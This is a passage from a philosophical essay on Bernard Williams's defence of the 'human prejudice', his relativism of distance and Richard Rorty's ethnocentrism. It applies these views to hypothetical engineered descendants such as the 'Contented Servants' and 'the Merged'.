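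Lewis's theory has a built-in connection between value and motivation, which he counted as a feature. On the rigid reading, this connection holds for us but not for engineered descendants. Smith discusses the philosopher Philippa Foot's example of a man who receives a letter written in the third person and replies in the first. He has broken a rule of etiquette even if he doesn't care. Smith concludes that recognising a norm is different from embracing it. A Servant who studied twenty-first-century English could work out what Ruth meant by "good" and agree that her own life was not good in that sense. She might find this interesting as history without being motivated to change anything.

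## Bernard Williams on taking the human side

A Servant may work out exactly what Ruth meant by "good" and find it merely interesting. Ruth may then wish for a judge above them both. The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought that no such judge exists and that human beings can do without one. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death, he argued that people may treat the fact that someone is human as a reason to help or spare her, with no further reason behind it. The standpoint reply is only that we must start from values we already hold. Williams adds that those values may openly favour our own side.

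### Importance to whom

Renaissance writers disagreed about human beings. Petrarch's followers celebrated their excellence, while Martin Luther thought them hideously fallen. But Williams says that nearly all of them assumed that humanity has some definite importance in the scheme of things. Even Luther, whose God had little admiration for human beings, believed that God paid attention to them. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell made the same assumption when he lamented the smallness of the earth in a vast and pitiless universe. Someone who thinks human life ranks very low on a cosmic scale of importance still assumes that such a scale exists. Williams thinks it doesn't, so human life can't rank high or low on it.

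His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it.
2. Human activities can therefore be important only from some creature's point of view, and so far the only one available is ours.
3. From our point of view human beings are very important, and many of our values refer to them. Human rights, for example, are rights that people have because they are human.
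4. People who give human beings special consideration need not believe that humans matter more than other creatures, full stop. They need only mean that humans matter more to us.
5. "It's a human being" can serve as a reason without further support, because loyalty to one's own species is an ethical concept that people already use.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. A human being judges from a human point of view, but she might still conclude that whales matter as much as people do. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but accepts that there is no necessary link between where our ethics comes from and whom it favours. So step 3 only describes what most people care about, and someone who doesn't share the preference has made no logical mistake.

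Critics attack step 5. They say that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white" or "he's a man", and they call the preference *speciesism*. Williams answers by looking at how racists and sexists have behaved. For a long time most of them simply discriminated and gave no reason. When they had to justify themselves, to their victims, to outsiders or in their own moments of doubt, they claimed that black people or women had weak intellects or characters, rather than just saying "because he's black". Such claims would at least have been relevant to who should get a job or a vote, but they were false, and people believed them because it suited their interests.

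People who favour human beings do so openly and don't defend it with further claims. When rescuers hear that there are people in a burning building, they don't ask how clever those people are. Human beings do differ spectacularly from other animals in language, culture and technology, but Williams can't see how this would justify eating pigs and not people. It would do so only if it were better for literature to flourish than for pigs to do whatever they do, and that again assumes a cosmic scale of value. He adds that if evolution has produced anything amazing, it is the variety of insects, which people kill with sprays.

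Williams admits that this contrast doesn't prove there is nothing wrong with preferring humans. A critic can say that a bias must be very deep if nobody can offer even a bad reason for it, and that humans profess it so cheerfully because pigs can't ask them to justify it. So Williams also examines what the critics would put in place of this preference.

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that killing a human being is usually worse than killing another animal because of features such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy, which make a creature a *person*. He thinks we should check each individual for these features. An embryo has none of them yet, and someone with severe dementia may have lost them. Williams asks why these features should count when being human doesn't. If the answer is that we prize them, we also prize being human. If the answer is that the world is simply better for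 containing them, then people are imagining that the universe favors the qualities they happen to have.

Williams does not defend every rule that people derive from the sanctity of human life. He thinks a human embryo is no more a human being than a fertilised egg is a chicken. He enjoys Jonathan Glover's remark to an opponent of abortion that if he were promised a chicken dinner and served an omelette of fertilised eggs, he would have a complaint.

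### The ideal observer

Singer has a further answer. As a utilitarian, he gives no ultimate importance to personhood. He thinks that suffering matters, and that persons can suffer in special ways. Many utilitarians explain this impartial concern for suffering with an imagined spectator, which Roderick Firth described in 1952 as omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate, "but otherwise normal". Williams concentrates on a simple version in which the *ideal observer* is benevolent, takes on all the suffering in the world equally, and wants there to be as little of it as possible. Ordinary sympathy weakens with distance and stops at the borders of family, nation or species. On this view, we should correct it by asking what the observer would favour.

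Williams has two complaints. First, it is unclear how the observer's view should guide what people do. Predators cause a great deal of suffering, so people who followed the observer would have to consider policing nature. Utilitarians usually reply that this would be a poor use of our time. Williams thinks they are rationalising a more basic sense that the idea is crazy. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, one of his opponents, doesn't find it crazy. Grau quotes a 2010 newspaper column in which McMahan was inclined to conclude that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct.

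Williams's second complaint is that people who use the model have never seriously imagined being the observer. Feeling every creature's pain at once, even for a few seconds, would be "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare". He thinks anyone who got an adequate idea of it and acted on it would destroy the planet if she could.

Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both replied that this counts only against people who want to minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness, and Singer has never been one of them. He says only an extreme pessimist would assume that an observer who also took on all the world's pleasures would want to destroy the planet. Grau thinks that Williams knew this and chose the simplest version because his point applies to every version. Grau compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who says he would not agree to build a happy world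 if it required the torture of one small child. A sane and decent person who really felt all that suffering might not be consoled by feeling the joy as well.

Singer has the stronger argument here, at least about what would be best overall. If a human mind broke down under the world's pain, that would be a fact about human minds and wouldn't show whether the world is worth having. But this reply weakens the utilitarian case for heeding the observer, which was that he feels everyone's pain as vividly as we feel our own. If he is only a way of picturing a sum, we need some other reason to be guided by the sum, and Williams would say we can only find it in sympathies we already have. He is not against extending those sympathies. He notes that the word "humane" covers kindness to animals, so concern for other creatures is already a human disposition and needs no outside observer to justify it.

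The observer would be of little help to Ruth in any case. If he only wants to reduce suffering, he has no objection to the Contented Servants. If he wants to satisfy as many desires as possible, he will want a great many Servants, because their desires are easy to satisfy. He would object to them only if somebody had given him an opinion about servitude, and then he would just be repeating Ruth's opinion back to her. Williams had argued similarly in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that the observer has to work with the bare idea of welfare, and that nobody who starts from that can find a consistent way back to the things people care about.

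### The managerial aliens

Williams says the only moral question about other animals is how we should treat them. They can't ask for a justification or understand one, so people will always have to act as their trustees. A white man who thought the only question about black people or women was how "we" should treat "them" would already be prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. Williams takes this difference as further evidence that the preference for humans is unlike racism.

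In *The Human Prejudice*, the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, but this is only a fact about life on earth at present. The paper allows for a point of view that belongs neither to us nor to the universe. We might one day meet other creatures with a view of our activities, and we might be able to respect that view. If they could argue and live by rules, anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would badly underestimate the problem.

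Some encounters with aliens would be easy to judge. If they wanted to eat us, it would be mad to debate their right to do so. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner on a tiger that attacks him: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." It would also be easy if they came to help us in ways we could recognise as help. A harder case involves aliens whose faces seethe with what look like worms, but who turn out to be kind and want to live rather closely with us. Philosophers may point out that kindness matters morally and ugliness doesn't, but the aliens' gentle aim might be to make the world more disgusting, as we would put it.

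In the hardest case, the aliens look quite pleasant and are extremely benevolent and reasonable. They have been much better than we have at running peaceful societies. They have learned that such societies need running, and that too much cultural independence or insistence on one's own species makes them unstable and destructive. So they propose to painlessly rid human beings of their prejudices and some of their cultural and other peculiarities.

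Williams expects humans to split into two groups. The *collaborators*, who he thinks will include the utilitarians, accept the proposal on principle, not just because the aliens are too strong to fight. The *resisters* organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares them to Basque separatists. "Basque" isn't an ethical concept, but loyalty to one's own people is, and the separatists appeal to it in an ethical dispute with other Basques, just as the resisters appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams's main lesson is that we already have the concept of loyalty to our species, which is why the rescuers at the burning building don't ask about anyone's intelligence. People have never needed to spell it out, because no other animal on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

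Williams doesn't think this sort of loyalty is always good. He mentions the lies, bullying rhetoric and violence that often go with ethnic movements. Some of this carries over to the way people express attachment to their species, and he thinks critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies towards animals.

The collaborators have to persuade other human beings, but they don't need arguments that only a human being could accept, any more than Basques who favour assimilation need peculiarly Basque arguments. They can rely on principles they share with the aliens. Those principles may not settle how the two species should live together, and then the best arrangement might be a non-aggression pact and keeping their distance. But if the two do have to live together, the shared principles might not even require the aliens to tolerate human peculiarities, since the aliens know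 from long experience that tolerating them leads to injustice. Williams concedes that on these assumptions the collaborators must be right.

Williams then considers that fair-minded and far-sighted aliens might decide that human prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. He doesn't say that they would think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But the collaborators might agree, and if they hesitated, he doesn't see how they could be sure that their hesitation was not another self-serving prejudice. At that point he thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

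Williams puts his question to someone who wants a higher authority to justify every human attachment. He invites her to notice that such an authority could order the removal of humanity, but he isn't arguing that the resisters are right. He thinks that people who look for such an authority end up either deceiving themselves that they have satisfied it or hating humanity because they never will.

A person might take a position between the two camps and oppose the removal because it is wrong to kill peaceful people, whoever they are. She isn't siding with her own species, since she would also object if the aliens planned to remove some third species of thinking creatures. Williams would ask how she can be sure that her rule against killing isn't a prejudice that happens to protect her. She doesn't have to be sure, because, as Vavova argues about beliefs in general, she needs a particular reason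 to think she is mistaken, and the mere possibility of bias isn't one. So the alien case is more troubling for people who would accept anything that led to the best total result than for people with other universal principles.

### Singer, McMahan and Savulescu reply

Singer answered the closing question directly. Grau quotes him as saying that the courageous thing is to resist tribal instinct and reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could conclude that there was no alternative to removing us, but said that if one did, we should accept the verdict.

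This answer is better than Williams's admirers tend to admit, because Singer can give it without believing in a cosmic point of view. Human standards can condemn human beings, as they do when people are ashamed of their own country. But Singer still has to work out what is right using the ethical ideas he has, and the aliens' agreement with his conclusion doesn't prove that he has stopped taking sides.

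Savulescu's 2010 essay on what we would owe to enhanced beings is the longest attack. He argues that we have duties to posthumans, beings enhanced far beyond the present human range, and he rejects species membership as a basis for moral status. Membership, he says, comes down to an ability to interbreed or a chromosomal structure, and neither matters morally. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of the people we know are made from silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we probably wouldn't mind much, and concludes that species can't be what we care about.

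Grau replies that this is the wrong idea of a species. Rescuers and mourners use an everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and includes attitudes about how to treat one. The silicon neighbours would fall under it. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, also defends Williams, chiefly against Savulescu, and tries to explain why views like Williams's look so misguided to people who favour genetic enhancement. According to Grau, she too denies that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, also thinks readers have misunderstood the essay.

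Savulescu also says that, on Williams's view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Williams did hold that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. But Grau points out that Williams counted loyalties, patterns of emotion and long-term projects among those motives, and allowed deliberation to involve imagination. Many parents who feel nothing could therefore come to care, and so have a reason to. There might still be a parent who could not, and Williams accepted that such a parent would have no reason to care. Readers who can't accept this have a real disagreement with him.

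To show that personhood is what we really value, Savulescu points to cases in which doctors withdraw feeding tubes from people with severe brain damage. Grau replies with an example that Diamond discussed in 1978. We don't eat our dead, although a corpse isn't rational or conscious. McMahan, who thinks that our treatment of a creature should depend on its own characteristics and not on its group, admits that his view makes this practice difficult to justify. He asks whether that should make us doubt the theory or the practice. Grau suspects that no argument will settle the question, because the disagreement reflects two different temperaments.

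Grau finds Savulescu evasive about the aliens. Savulescu says that a person may resist them out of self-interest, which leaves open whether a moral argument could support her. He also thinks that moral status comes in degrees and that, on the view he favours, smarter people have more of a right to live. He concludes that "we might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams warned that "person" sounds like the name of a kind of creature but actually picks out whoever passes some mark on a scale. Savulescu accepts the scale, so anyone who outscores us could use it against us. This is the most important difference between Williams and Savulescu for the question about engineered descendants, because Savulescu's standard would let the makers of cleverer people claim that our own standard requires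 us to give way.

### Descendants who can answer back

Williams's appeal to the human side probably doesn't support Ruth against every engineered descendant, because some of them may be human too. On Grau's everyday idea of a human being, which his defence needs, the Contented Servants are probably human, since they talk, work, make friends and die. Loyalty to one's species would then be a reason to care how their lives go, and it would support Ruth's objection to making them servants. The Merged are harder to place, because people who remember each other's childhoods might not fit the everyday idea easily. Artificial minds would fit it even less easily, but the silicon neighbours didn't fit it easily either, and Grau counts them as human without hesitation.

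The descendants also differ from animals in the respect that Williams emphasises, because once they exist they will be able to ask why their makers made them as they did. Until then, somebody has to decide for them, as people decide for animals. But this trusteeship is temporary, and the makers should expect to have to answer for it.

This makes the Contented Servants look worse. Williams says that oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves and no longer through sympathetic members of the group that oppresses them. The Servants can speak, but their makers have ensured that they will never ask for emancipation. If the makers had also removed the Servants' ability to ask for justifications, they would have turned possible partners in an argument into creatures about whom the only question is how to treat them, and the makers could not then use that as an excuse.

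The Wider Circle are barely on another side. They have extended a sympathy that Williams already calls humane, and they can argue with Ruth from premises she partly accepts. The makers of the Merged, by contrast, resemble the managerial aliens, since they remove a human peculiarity, the wish for privacy, perhaps for the sake of peace. But the aliens take peculiarities away from people who have them, whereas no living person loses her privacy when somebody creates the Merged. Ruth therefore can't say with Stirner that she is defending herself. She could make the weaker plea that she is defending a way of life she wants to continue, and Williams respects the thought that such loyalties can give a life a rich and particular character.

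### Real and notional confrontations

The aliens land among living people, but the descendants may live centuries after their makers. Williams had separate views on judging people distant in time, and those views are in tension with his partisanship.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams calls an outlook a *real option* for a group if they already have it or could go over to it. They could go over to it if they could live by it in their actual historical circumstances without losing touch with reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Two outlooks are in *real confrontation* when there is a group for whom each is a real option. The confrontation is *notional* when some people know about both outlooks but at least one of them isn't a real option. The life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone today, and enthusiasts who dressed up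 as samurai would be pretending.

Options can also be open to only one side. Members of a surviving traditional society can take up some form of modern life, but modern people can't take up that society's way of life, however much they long to.

Williams's *relativism of distance* is the view that words of appraisal, such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", apply to another outlook only when the confrontation is real. In notional confrontations people make no such judgments. Williams rejects the popular relativism that tells everyone to respect everyone else's morality, which he thinks is confused because it is itself a morality of universal toleration. People from a culture without human sacrifice may be horrified when they meet one that practises it, and their horror does not rest on a misunderstanding. He also thinks that geographical distance no longer matters, since all cultures alive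 today really confront one another. Richard Rorty objected to the distinction between real and notional confrontations, but even people who accept it can doubt that it should stop anyone from judging outlooks they confront only notionally.

We can judge an outlook false even when our confrontation with it is notional, meaning that we couldn't actually adopt it. No modern chemist could go back to the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but chemists still say the theory is false. Williams accepts this. His relativism about ethics depends on a further claim, that when people disagree about how to live, nothing independent of their outlooks decides who is right. Even then, he offers relativism as a fitting response to that claim, not as something that follows from it. He thinks that people who understand why outlooks vary so much would be responding inadequately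 if they simply went on saying that they were right and everybody else was wrong.

Williams limits his relativism in two ways. It applies only to whole outlooks, which people have to imagine concretely and not as part of a fairy tale. It also may not apply to justice. Modern ideas of justice descend from medieval ones, so it can still make sense to ask whether a past hierarchy was unjust. *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* notes that this is the only exception he was prepared to make. He had defended the relativism without qualification in a 1974–75 paper, but said in the book that he no longer wanted to.

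### Future generations and their makers

The book's ninth chapter ends by discussing later generations. Williams calls them the unique case in which our confrontation with other people's values can be purely notional while we still bear some responsibility for those values, since we can try to "seal our values into future generations" or choose not to. He thinks we should not try, because to do so confidently we would have to be convinced that our values were objective, which he thinks would be a mistake. We may try to pass on more to our own children, because wanting to reproduce one's values is part of having them. He thinks we should leave more distant generations the means for a decent life, our knowledge, and the habits of free inquiry and reflection. If new developments gave us more influence over their outlooks, he thinks we would do better not to use it.

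Williams wrote this in 1985, and it bears directly on the makers of the test futures. It also seems to imply that if Ruth's confrontation with the Merged is merely notional, she should neither condemn their way of life nor try to prevent it by sealing in her love of privacy.

But a future that people can choose to bring about may not be notional for them, though by the letter of Williams's definition it still could be. He counts an outlook as a real option for people only if they could come to live inside it themselves, and Ruth's generation can create the Merged without being able to become them. If the same technology could merge the memories of adults who wanted it, the outlook would be a real option for Ruth and the confrontation would be real. It is odd, though, that her right to judge the Merged should depend on whether the procedure works on adults or only on embryos.

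Williams's reason for drawing the distinction suggests a different answer. He says the most important question is whether people still have to settle which way of life one of the groups will lead. Nobody has to decide whether there will be samurai in the twelfth century, but somebody does have to decide whether to make the Merged. If Ruth's neighbour wants to create them and Ruth doesn't, each could come round to the other's opinion, so the two neighbours are in real confrontation. To argue about the decision, they have to say what would be good or bad about a life of shared memories. So even if Ruth should not judge the Merged as a historian might judge a vanished people, she can judge a proposal to make them.

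The relativism of distance is more plausible for futures that nobody is choosing. Robin Hanson expects human values to drift a long way without anyone directing the change. If he is right, people a thousand years from now may live in ways that no one alive today could adopt or prevent, and Ruth's verdict on them would not settle any choice.

The Contented Servants show most clearly why the strict definition isn't enough on its own. Williams says that modern people could never recreate a contented hierarchy of the past, because someone would have to stop them from asking questions that are now available to them. So the Servants' outlook isn't a real option for Ruth, and by the strict definition she would have to withhold judgment about the society that most people are surest about. Williams's exception for justice allows her to judge it. He approves of critical theory's question of whether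 people accept a justification for power only because that power has made them accept it, and the Servants plainly do.

Caring about animals as the Wider Circle do is a real option for Ruth, since some people already live that way. But the Wider Circle may be unable to return to our outlook, just as we can't become samurai. If so, their horror at us would be out of place on Williams's view, unless the treatment of animals counts as a matter of justice.

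Anyone who designs a mind can't follow Williams's advice simply by standing back. When he wrote, people could influence remote generations only weakly, and they could decline to do so. A designer who makes a mind has to give it some values or choose a process that will. She can refuse to make it, or she can try to pass on only what Williams recommends, which would mean making minds that can question what their makers gave them.

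In another of his examples, Martians threaten to destroy the earth unless human beings agree on a form of ethical life, and they bring the agreement about within a couple of generations. To maintain it, they might have to keep people frightened, destroy their power of reflection or supply a powerful myth. If the Martians could go away and leave people to live by it stably and reflectively, Williams thinks they would have given us a satisfactory way of life, though their having forced it on us would not be what made it satisfactory.

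Makers could apply the same test to their descendants. The Merged might pass it, if they could think hard about privacy and still prefer to do without it. Servants whose makers had blocked such reflection would fail. But Servants who could reflect freely and still wanted to serve would pass, so Ruth would need the argument from justice against them.

Free reflection is not neutral either. Williams says that a society devoted to it is a particular kind of society, and that the ways of life it rules out could include the ones most worth living.

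## Richard Rorty's ethnocentrism

Williams accepted that free reflection belongs to one kind of society among others. The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) agreed and did not regret it. He was a pragmatist in the tradition of William James and John Dewey, so he judged ideas by what they help people do rather than by how accurately they represent the world. He thought liberals could defend toleration and free inquiry, but only in terms that liberals already accept. He called this view ethnocentrism, a word most people use as a criticism. It makes the standpoint reply social, because Ruth now judges the Merged as a member of a community and argues with others who share many of her beliefs.

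### Three views called relativism

Rorty set out the view in "Solidarity or Objectivity?" (1985). He begins with two ways people make sense of their lives. Some tell a story about their contribution to a community, which could be their own, a distant one or an imaginary one made up of heroes from history and fiction. Rorty calls this the desire for solidarity. Others describe their relation to something that isn't human, such as reality as it is in itself, which he calls the desire for objectivity. He says a pragmatist can keep the word "objectivity" if she uses it to mean the desire for as much agreement as possible with as many people as possible.

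Opponents call this relativism. Rorty answers that they use the word for three different views:

1. Every belief is as good as every other.
2. "True" has many meanings, one for each way of justifying beliefs.
3. There is nothing to say about truth or rationality beyond describing the familiar ways in which a given society, ours, justifies beliefs.

He rejects the first view as self-refuting, since anyone who holds it must admit that its denial is just as good. He finds the second eccentric because he thinks "true" means the same in every culture, just as "here" means the same everywhere even though people use it for different places. He accepts only the third view, and he denies that it is relativism, because people who hold it don't claim that truth is relative to anything. They claim only that we should stop looking for a theory of truth that goes deeper than our practices.

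Rorty lists "good" alongside "here" as a word of this flexible kind. Someone who says "It will rain here in 2300" is talking about the place where she is standing now. If "good" works like "here", then Ruth applies her own standard when she calls a future society bad, and the Contented Servants apply theirs when they praise it. This differs from the flexible reading of "good", on which the Servants' approval would be enough to make their lives good.

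For Rorty, to be ethnocentric is to divide people into those to whom one must justify one's beliefs and everybody else. The first group shares enough of one's beliefs for a productive conversation. A doctor can defend a vaccine to another doctor by citing a trial, but the trial will do little to persuade someone who thinks illness is a punishment for sin. Rorty says everyone is ethnocentric in this sense during a real debate, even those who praise objectivity at their desks.

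In the introduction to his 1991 essay collection *Objectivity, Relativism, and Truth*, Rorty distinguished two senses of "ethnocentrism". In the first, it is the inescapable condition, roughly, of being a finite creature who grew up somewhere. In the second, it is loyalty to a particular group, which for Rorty was the liberal culture of the rich North Atlantic democracies. The inescapable condition does not support this particular loyalty, because Spartans, who were loyal to a very different culture, shared the same condition.

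So Rorty needs some other defence of liberal habits, and he admits that the one he offers is circular. He compares societies that have these habits with societies that lack them, and suggests that nobody who had experienced both would prefer to live without them. He cites Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. The defence is circular because liberals describe the advantages of their societies in liberal terms. Praise has to use some vocabulary, and a theocracy's would favour theocracy. Rorty concludes that in practice we must privilege our own group, even though no non-circular argument justifies doing so. He adds that nothing is immune from criticism, but that we have no duty to justify everything.

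Rorty's appeal to people who have experienced both ways of life is the least circular part of this defence, and it resembles Glover's symmetry test. Refugees from dictatorships provide real evidence of this kind. But the test can't settle a dispute with the Contented Servants, so a defender of liberal habits would have to answer them with only the circular part of the argument.

The Spanish-language article *About the "Ethnocentrism" as a Middle Way Between Unconditional Validity and Non-Cognitivism* goes further, arguing that if nobody can justify a belief on neutral ground, then nobody can justify it at all, and that Rorty falls back on calling such beliefs inevitable, given "our" history and education. If Rorty thought that inevitability made a belief justified, Enoch's example of the chess player who can't leave the game would refute him. But the article's standard is also too strict,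 because if no neutral ground exists, it condemns every belief, including belief in the standard. The better objection is that the Spartan can give a circular defence of his own values, so the liberal's circular defence gives him no reason to become a liberal.

### Abandoning ship

Neurath used his boat to describe how scientists revise their theories, and Rorty uses it to explain which political suggestions his own community can take seriously. He imagines a revolutionary who says that nobody could make a seaworthy boat from our planks and that we should abandon ship. Rorty says we can understand this suggestion but can't take it seriously, because we wouldn't know how to act on it. He adopts William James's term "live option" for a choice that a person could bring herself to make, and says that abandoning ship is not a live option for us.

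Rorty accepts that conversion is a live option for some people, who have always hoped to become a "New Being", a phrase with Christian roots, and would rather be converted than persuaded. A person who is persuaded moves to a new belief from beliefs she already has, and she can say how she got there. A convert changes so much at once that what convinces her now would not have convinced her before. Someone could convert to the outlook of the Nazis, or away from it, but Rorty thinks the convert would not get there by inference from premises both sides had shared.

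Rorty describes his own community as secular liberal intellectuals who want to change their minds through persuasion. They want to be able to explain any change afterwards and so justify themselves to their earlier selves. Ruth could do this when she narrowed her judgment about solitude, because she could tell her earlier self about the friend from the crowded house without relying on anything that self would have rejected. Rorty does not claim that reason or human nature requires this of everyone. "It is just the way we live now," he says. He offers it as a liberal preference, not as a general test of whether a change of values is an improvement.

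His later work makes the line between persuasion and conversion harder to draw. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he argued that the largest changes of outlook seldom come from arguments. On his account, Europeans came to accept Galileo's mechanics and socialist politics by gradually losing the habit of using some words and picking up the habit of using others, rather than by weighing reasons by shared standards and then deciding. They could later make the change look sensible, but they did so in the new words. If Ruth learned over many years to talk as the Merged do, she might have an excellent explanation of the change that her earlier self could not follow.

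Rorty also gives no argument that a community's values are sound. If some fault runs through all of them, as Street suspects evolution's influence does, the revolutionary may be right even though nobody in the community can take him seriously. Rorty would ask what the community is supposed to do about it. He is in favour of examining particular values, but a general suspicion of all of them gives people no particular value to revise.

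### Geertz and the kidney machine

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1985), in *The Uses of Diversity*, objected that people who settle comfortably into their own culture stop learning from others. He was attacking both Rorty, who had written in 1983 that loyalty to itself is "loyalty enough" for a liberal society, and the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had shocked his hosts at UNESCO in 1971 by defending a degree of indifference to other cultures. Lévi-Strauss thought cultures stay creative only if they remain partly closed to one another. He compared them to trains on separate tracks, whose passengers see a train going the other way only as a blur.

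Geertz accepts that everyone has their own commitments, just as everyone has their own headaches. He objects to ethnocentrism because it stops people from finding out what sort of creatures they are, which they learn partly from how they differ from other people. He borrows Bernard Williams's contrast between "alternatives to us" and "alternatives for us". Geertz thinks Rorty and Lévi-Strauss treat other ways of life only as alternatives to us, meaning lives we would have led if we had been born elsewhere, and so miss how getting to know such a life can change a person's mind.

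Geertz also denies that a "we" has clear boundaries. Lévi-Strauss's train metaphor implies that strangeness begins at the border, but Geertz thinks it begins at the skin, so a soccer fan next door may be as hard to understand as a foreigner. Moral conflicts that once arose between distant societies now arise within a single city. He illustrates this with a case that another anthropologist told him was real.

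Young doctors from the northeastern United States ran a public dialysis programme in the southwest. Kidney machines were scarce, so the doctors assigned them by medical need and order of application. One patient, an American Indian, got a place and refused to stop drinking or even cut down, although dialysis works over a long period only for patients who keep to a strict diet. He meant to go on drinking for as long as the machine kept him alive. The doctors thought he was keeping out someone who would make better use of the machine, but they could not bring themselves to remove him. He kept all his appointments for several years until he died.

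Geertz thinks the doctors had a case, and he does not say that either side should have won. He is depressed that nobody involved learned anything about the others or themselves, and he says the whole thing "took place in the dark". The doctors and the patient each needed enough imagination to grasp an outlook they could not adopt. Geertz sympathises with the patient without sharing his view, because he knows something of the history that led the man to it.

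Geertz prefers real cases to invented ones and complains that philosophers have become too fond of stories about people who swap memories while they sleep. He would probably have had little patience with the Merged. But his point still applies to Ruth, who has spent more time asking how the Merged differ from her than asking what it would be like to be one of them.

Rorty replied in "On Ethnocentrism" (1986) that a culture could be as closed as Geertz feared, but that his own was not. Liberals pride themselves on making their culture more open to outsiders and enlarging its sympathies, he said. Their heroes include people who made it more tolerant, and their villains include people who tried to make it less so. On this account, a liberal who is loyal to her own culture is committed to listening to outsiders, and Geertz's objection to closed cultures is itself a good example of liberal culture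 at work.

Rorty directed his ethnocentrism at liberals who had become embarrassed by their convictions. He said they would rather die than be ethnocentric, but ethnocentrism is precisely the conviction that one would rather die than share certain beliefs. He wanted to free them from thinking that they needed a theory of human nature before they could prefer openness to its opposite. In his view, an open society is no closer to the essence of humanity than a closed one, but liberals may still prefer it.

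Rorty was also less gloomy than Geertz about the kidney machine. The patient had a place in the queue and the institutions honoured it, and Rorty thought the doctors could do their job properly without seeing the world as the patient did. He distinguished "agents of love" from "agents of justice". Agents of love, such as novelists, journalists and ethnographers, bring neglected people to a society's attention by showing that their odd behaviour makes sense. Once the society has noticed these people, agents of justice, such as judges and officials, make sure they are treated the same as everyone else. Geertz had said that the world was coming to resemble a Kuwaiti bazaar more than an English gentlemen's club. Rorty hoped for a bazaar surrounded by many private clubs. People would haggle peacefully in the bazaar by day with neighbours whose beliefs appalled them, then go back to their friends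 in the clubs.

Rorty is right that fair rules for the queue protected the patient from doctors who disliked his way of life, and more imagination might not have protected him as well. But his general reply relies on a flattering description of liberal culture, which liberals have a motive to accept. The doctors belonged to that culture, and according to Geertz they would have found some pretext for moving the patient down the queue if they had seen the problem in time. *Ethnocentrism*, an article that reads Rorty alongside the work of Randy David, suggests the word "egotism" for cultural ethnocentrism that resists openness, creativity and social change. The word usefully separates refusing to listen from starting from one's own culture, which everyone does, but people who refuse to listen may be the last to notice that they are doing so.

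### A disagreement with Williams

Rorty found Williams's distinction between real and notional confrontations illuminating, and in a note to "Solidarity or Objectivity?" he compared it with his own account of whom we can argue with. On that account, some people's beliefs overlap so little with ours that their failure to agree raises no doubt in our minds. But Rorty objected that Williams allowed people to judge a remote society's physics and not its ethics. He saw no reason for the difference and thought Williams insisted on it only because he wanted to be a realist about science.

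In Rorty's view, being unable to persuade someone is a practical limit on argument, and it doesn't stop us from judging her. We can say that a remote people's cosmology is false and that some of their customs are cruel, even if we could never persuade them. This suits Ruth, since it avoids the odd result that she may judge the Merged only if the memory-sharing procedure works on adults. But Rorty's position requires giving up the idea that physics answers to the world in a way that ethics doesn't, and many people who share Ruth's view of the Merged would be very reluctant to do that.

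### Agreement and being right

The most serious criticism of Rorty is that a community can agree and still be wrong. If justifying a belief means satisfying the people one talks to, Rorty's account does not seem to explain how they could all be mistaken.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this criticism most persistently. In his 1993 essay *Hilary Putnam and the Relativist Menace*, Rorty says that people often asked each of them where he disagreed with the other, because they shared several views that most philosophers reject. Both thought that nobody can step outside human thought to compare it with reality, and that standards of justification have a history and reflect human interests. But in *Realism with a Human Face* (1990), Putnam held that whether a statement is warranted does not depend on whether most of the speaker's peers would say it is.

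Rorty disagrees. He imagines a woman who asserts something that almost everyone around her thinks is crazy, even after they have listened patiently and tried to change her mind. Rorty says she could still be warranted only if there were a natural order of reasons that did not depend on anyone's ability to convince others, and he does not believe there is one. He concludes that whether a person is warranted is a sociological question about how her peers receive what she says.

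Джохадзе (2020), in *Социоэтноцентризм Рорти*, a Russian article on Rorty's "socio-ethnocentrism", points out that the overwhelming majority do not share Rorty's rejection of the idea that beliefs represent reality. So if warrant is what one's community accepts, Rorty lacked warrant for rejecting that idea. He could answer that he was recommending a change in how people talk, and that reformers usually start in a minority. But if he had good reasons for the change before anybody accepted it, then it seems a person can have good reasons that her peers reject.

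In Putnam's most troubling example, a fascist movement wins, and people come to feel that they are coping better because they deal savagely with Jews, foreigners and communists. If the movement's opponents had won, people would also have felt that they were coping better. Putnam asks how Rorty can call one outcome a reform and the other a disaster if "better" means only that things come to seem better to those who live with the result.

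Rorty replied that he meant better according to people whom we could recognise as better versions of ourselves, not according to whoever comes next. Their beliefs may be very different from ours, as long as they came to them by a process that we would count as rational persuasion. He added that our recently acquired values include an interest in avoiding brainwashing and a liking for free universities and a free press. The fascists' successors do not count, because their approval came from terror and propaganda.

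This is Rorty's best answer, and it means that a majority cannot make itself right by producing people who agree with it. But he has replaced the agreement of actual people with that of improved people, and liberals decide what counts as an improvement. Blackburn's quasi-realism faced the same difficulty. If liberals have a fault that even the best of them would never see as a fault, Rorty cannot explain what makes them wrong. He thought this worry was idle because, on his view, to say that a justified belief may not be true is just to say that somebody may come up with a better idea.

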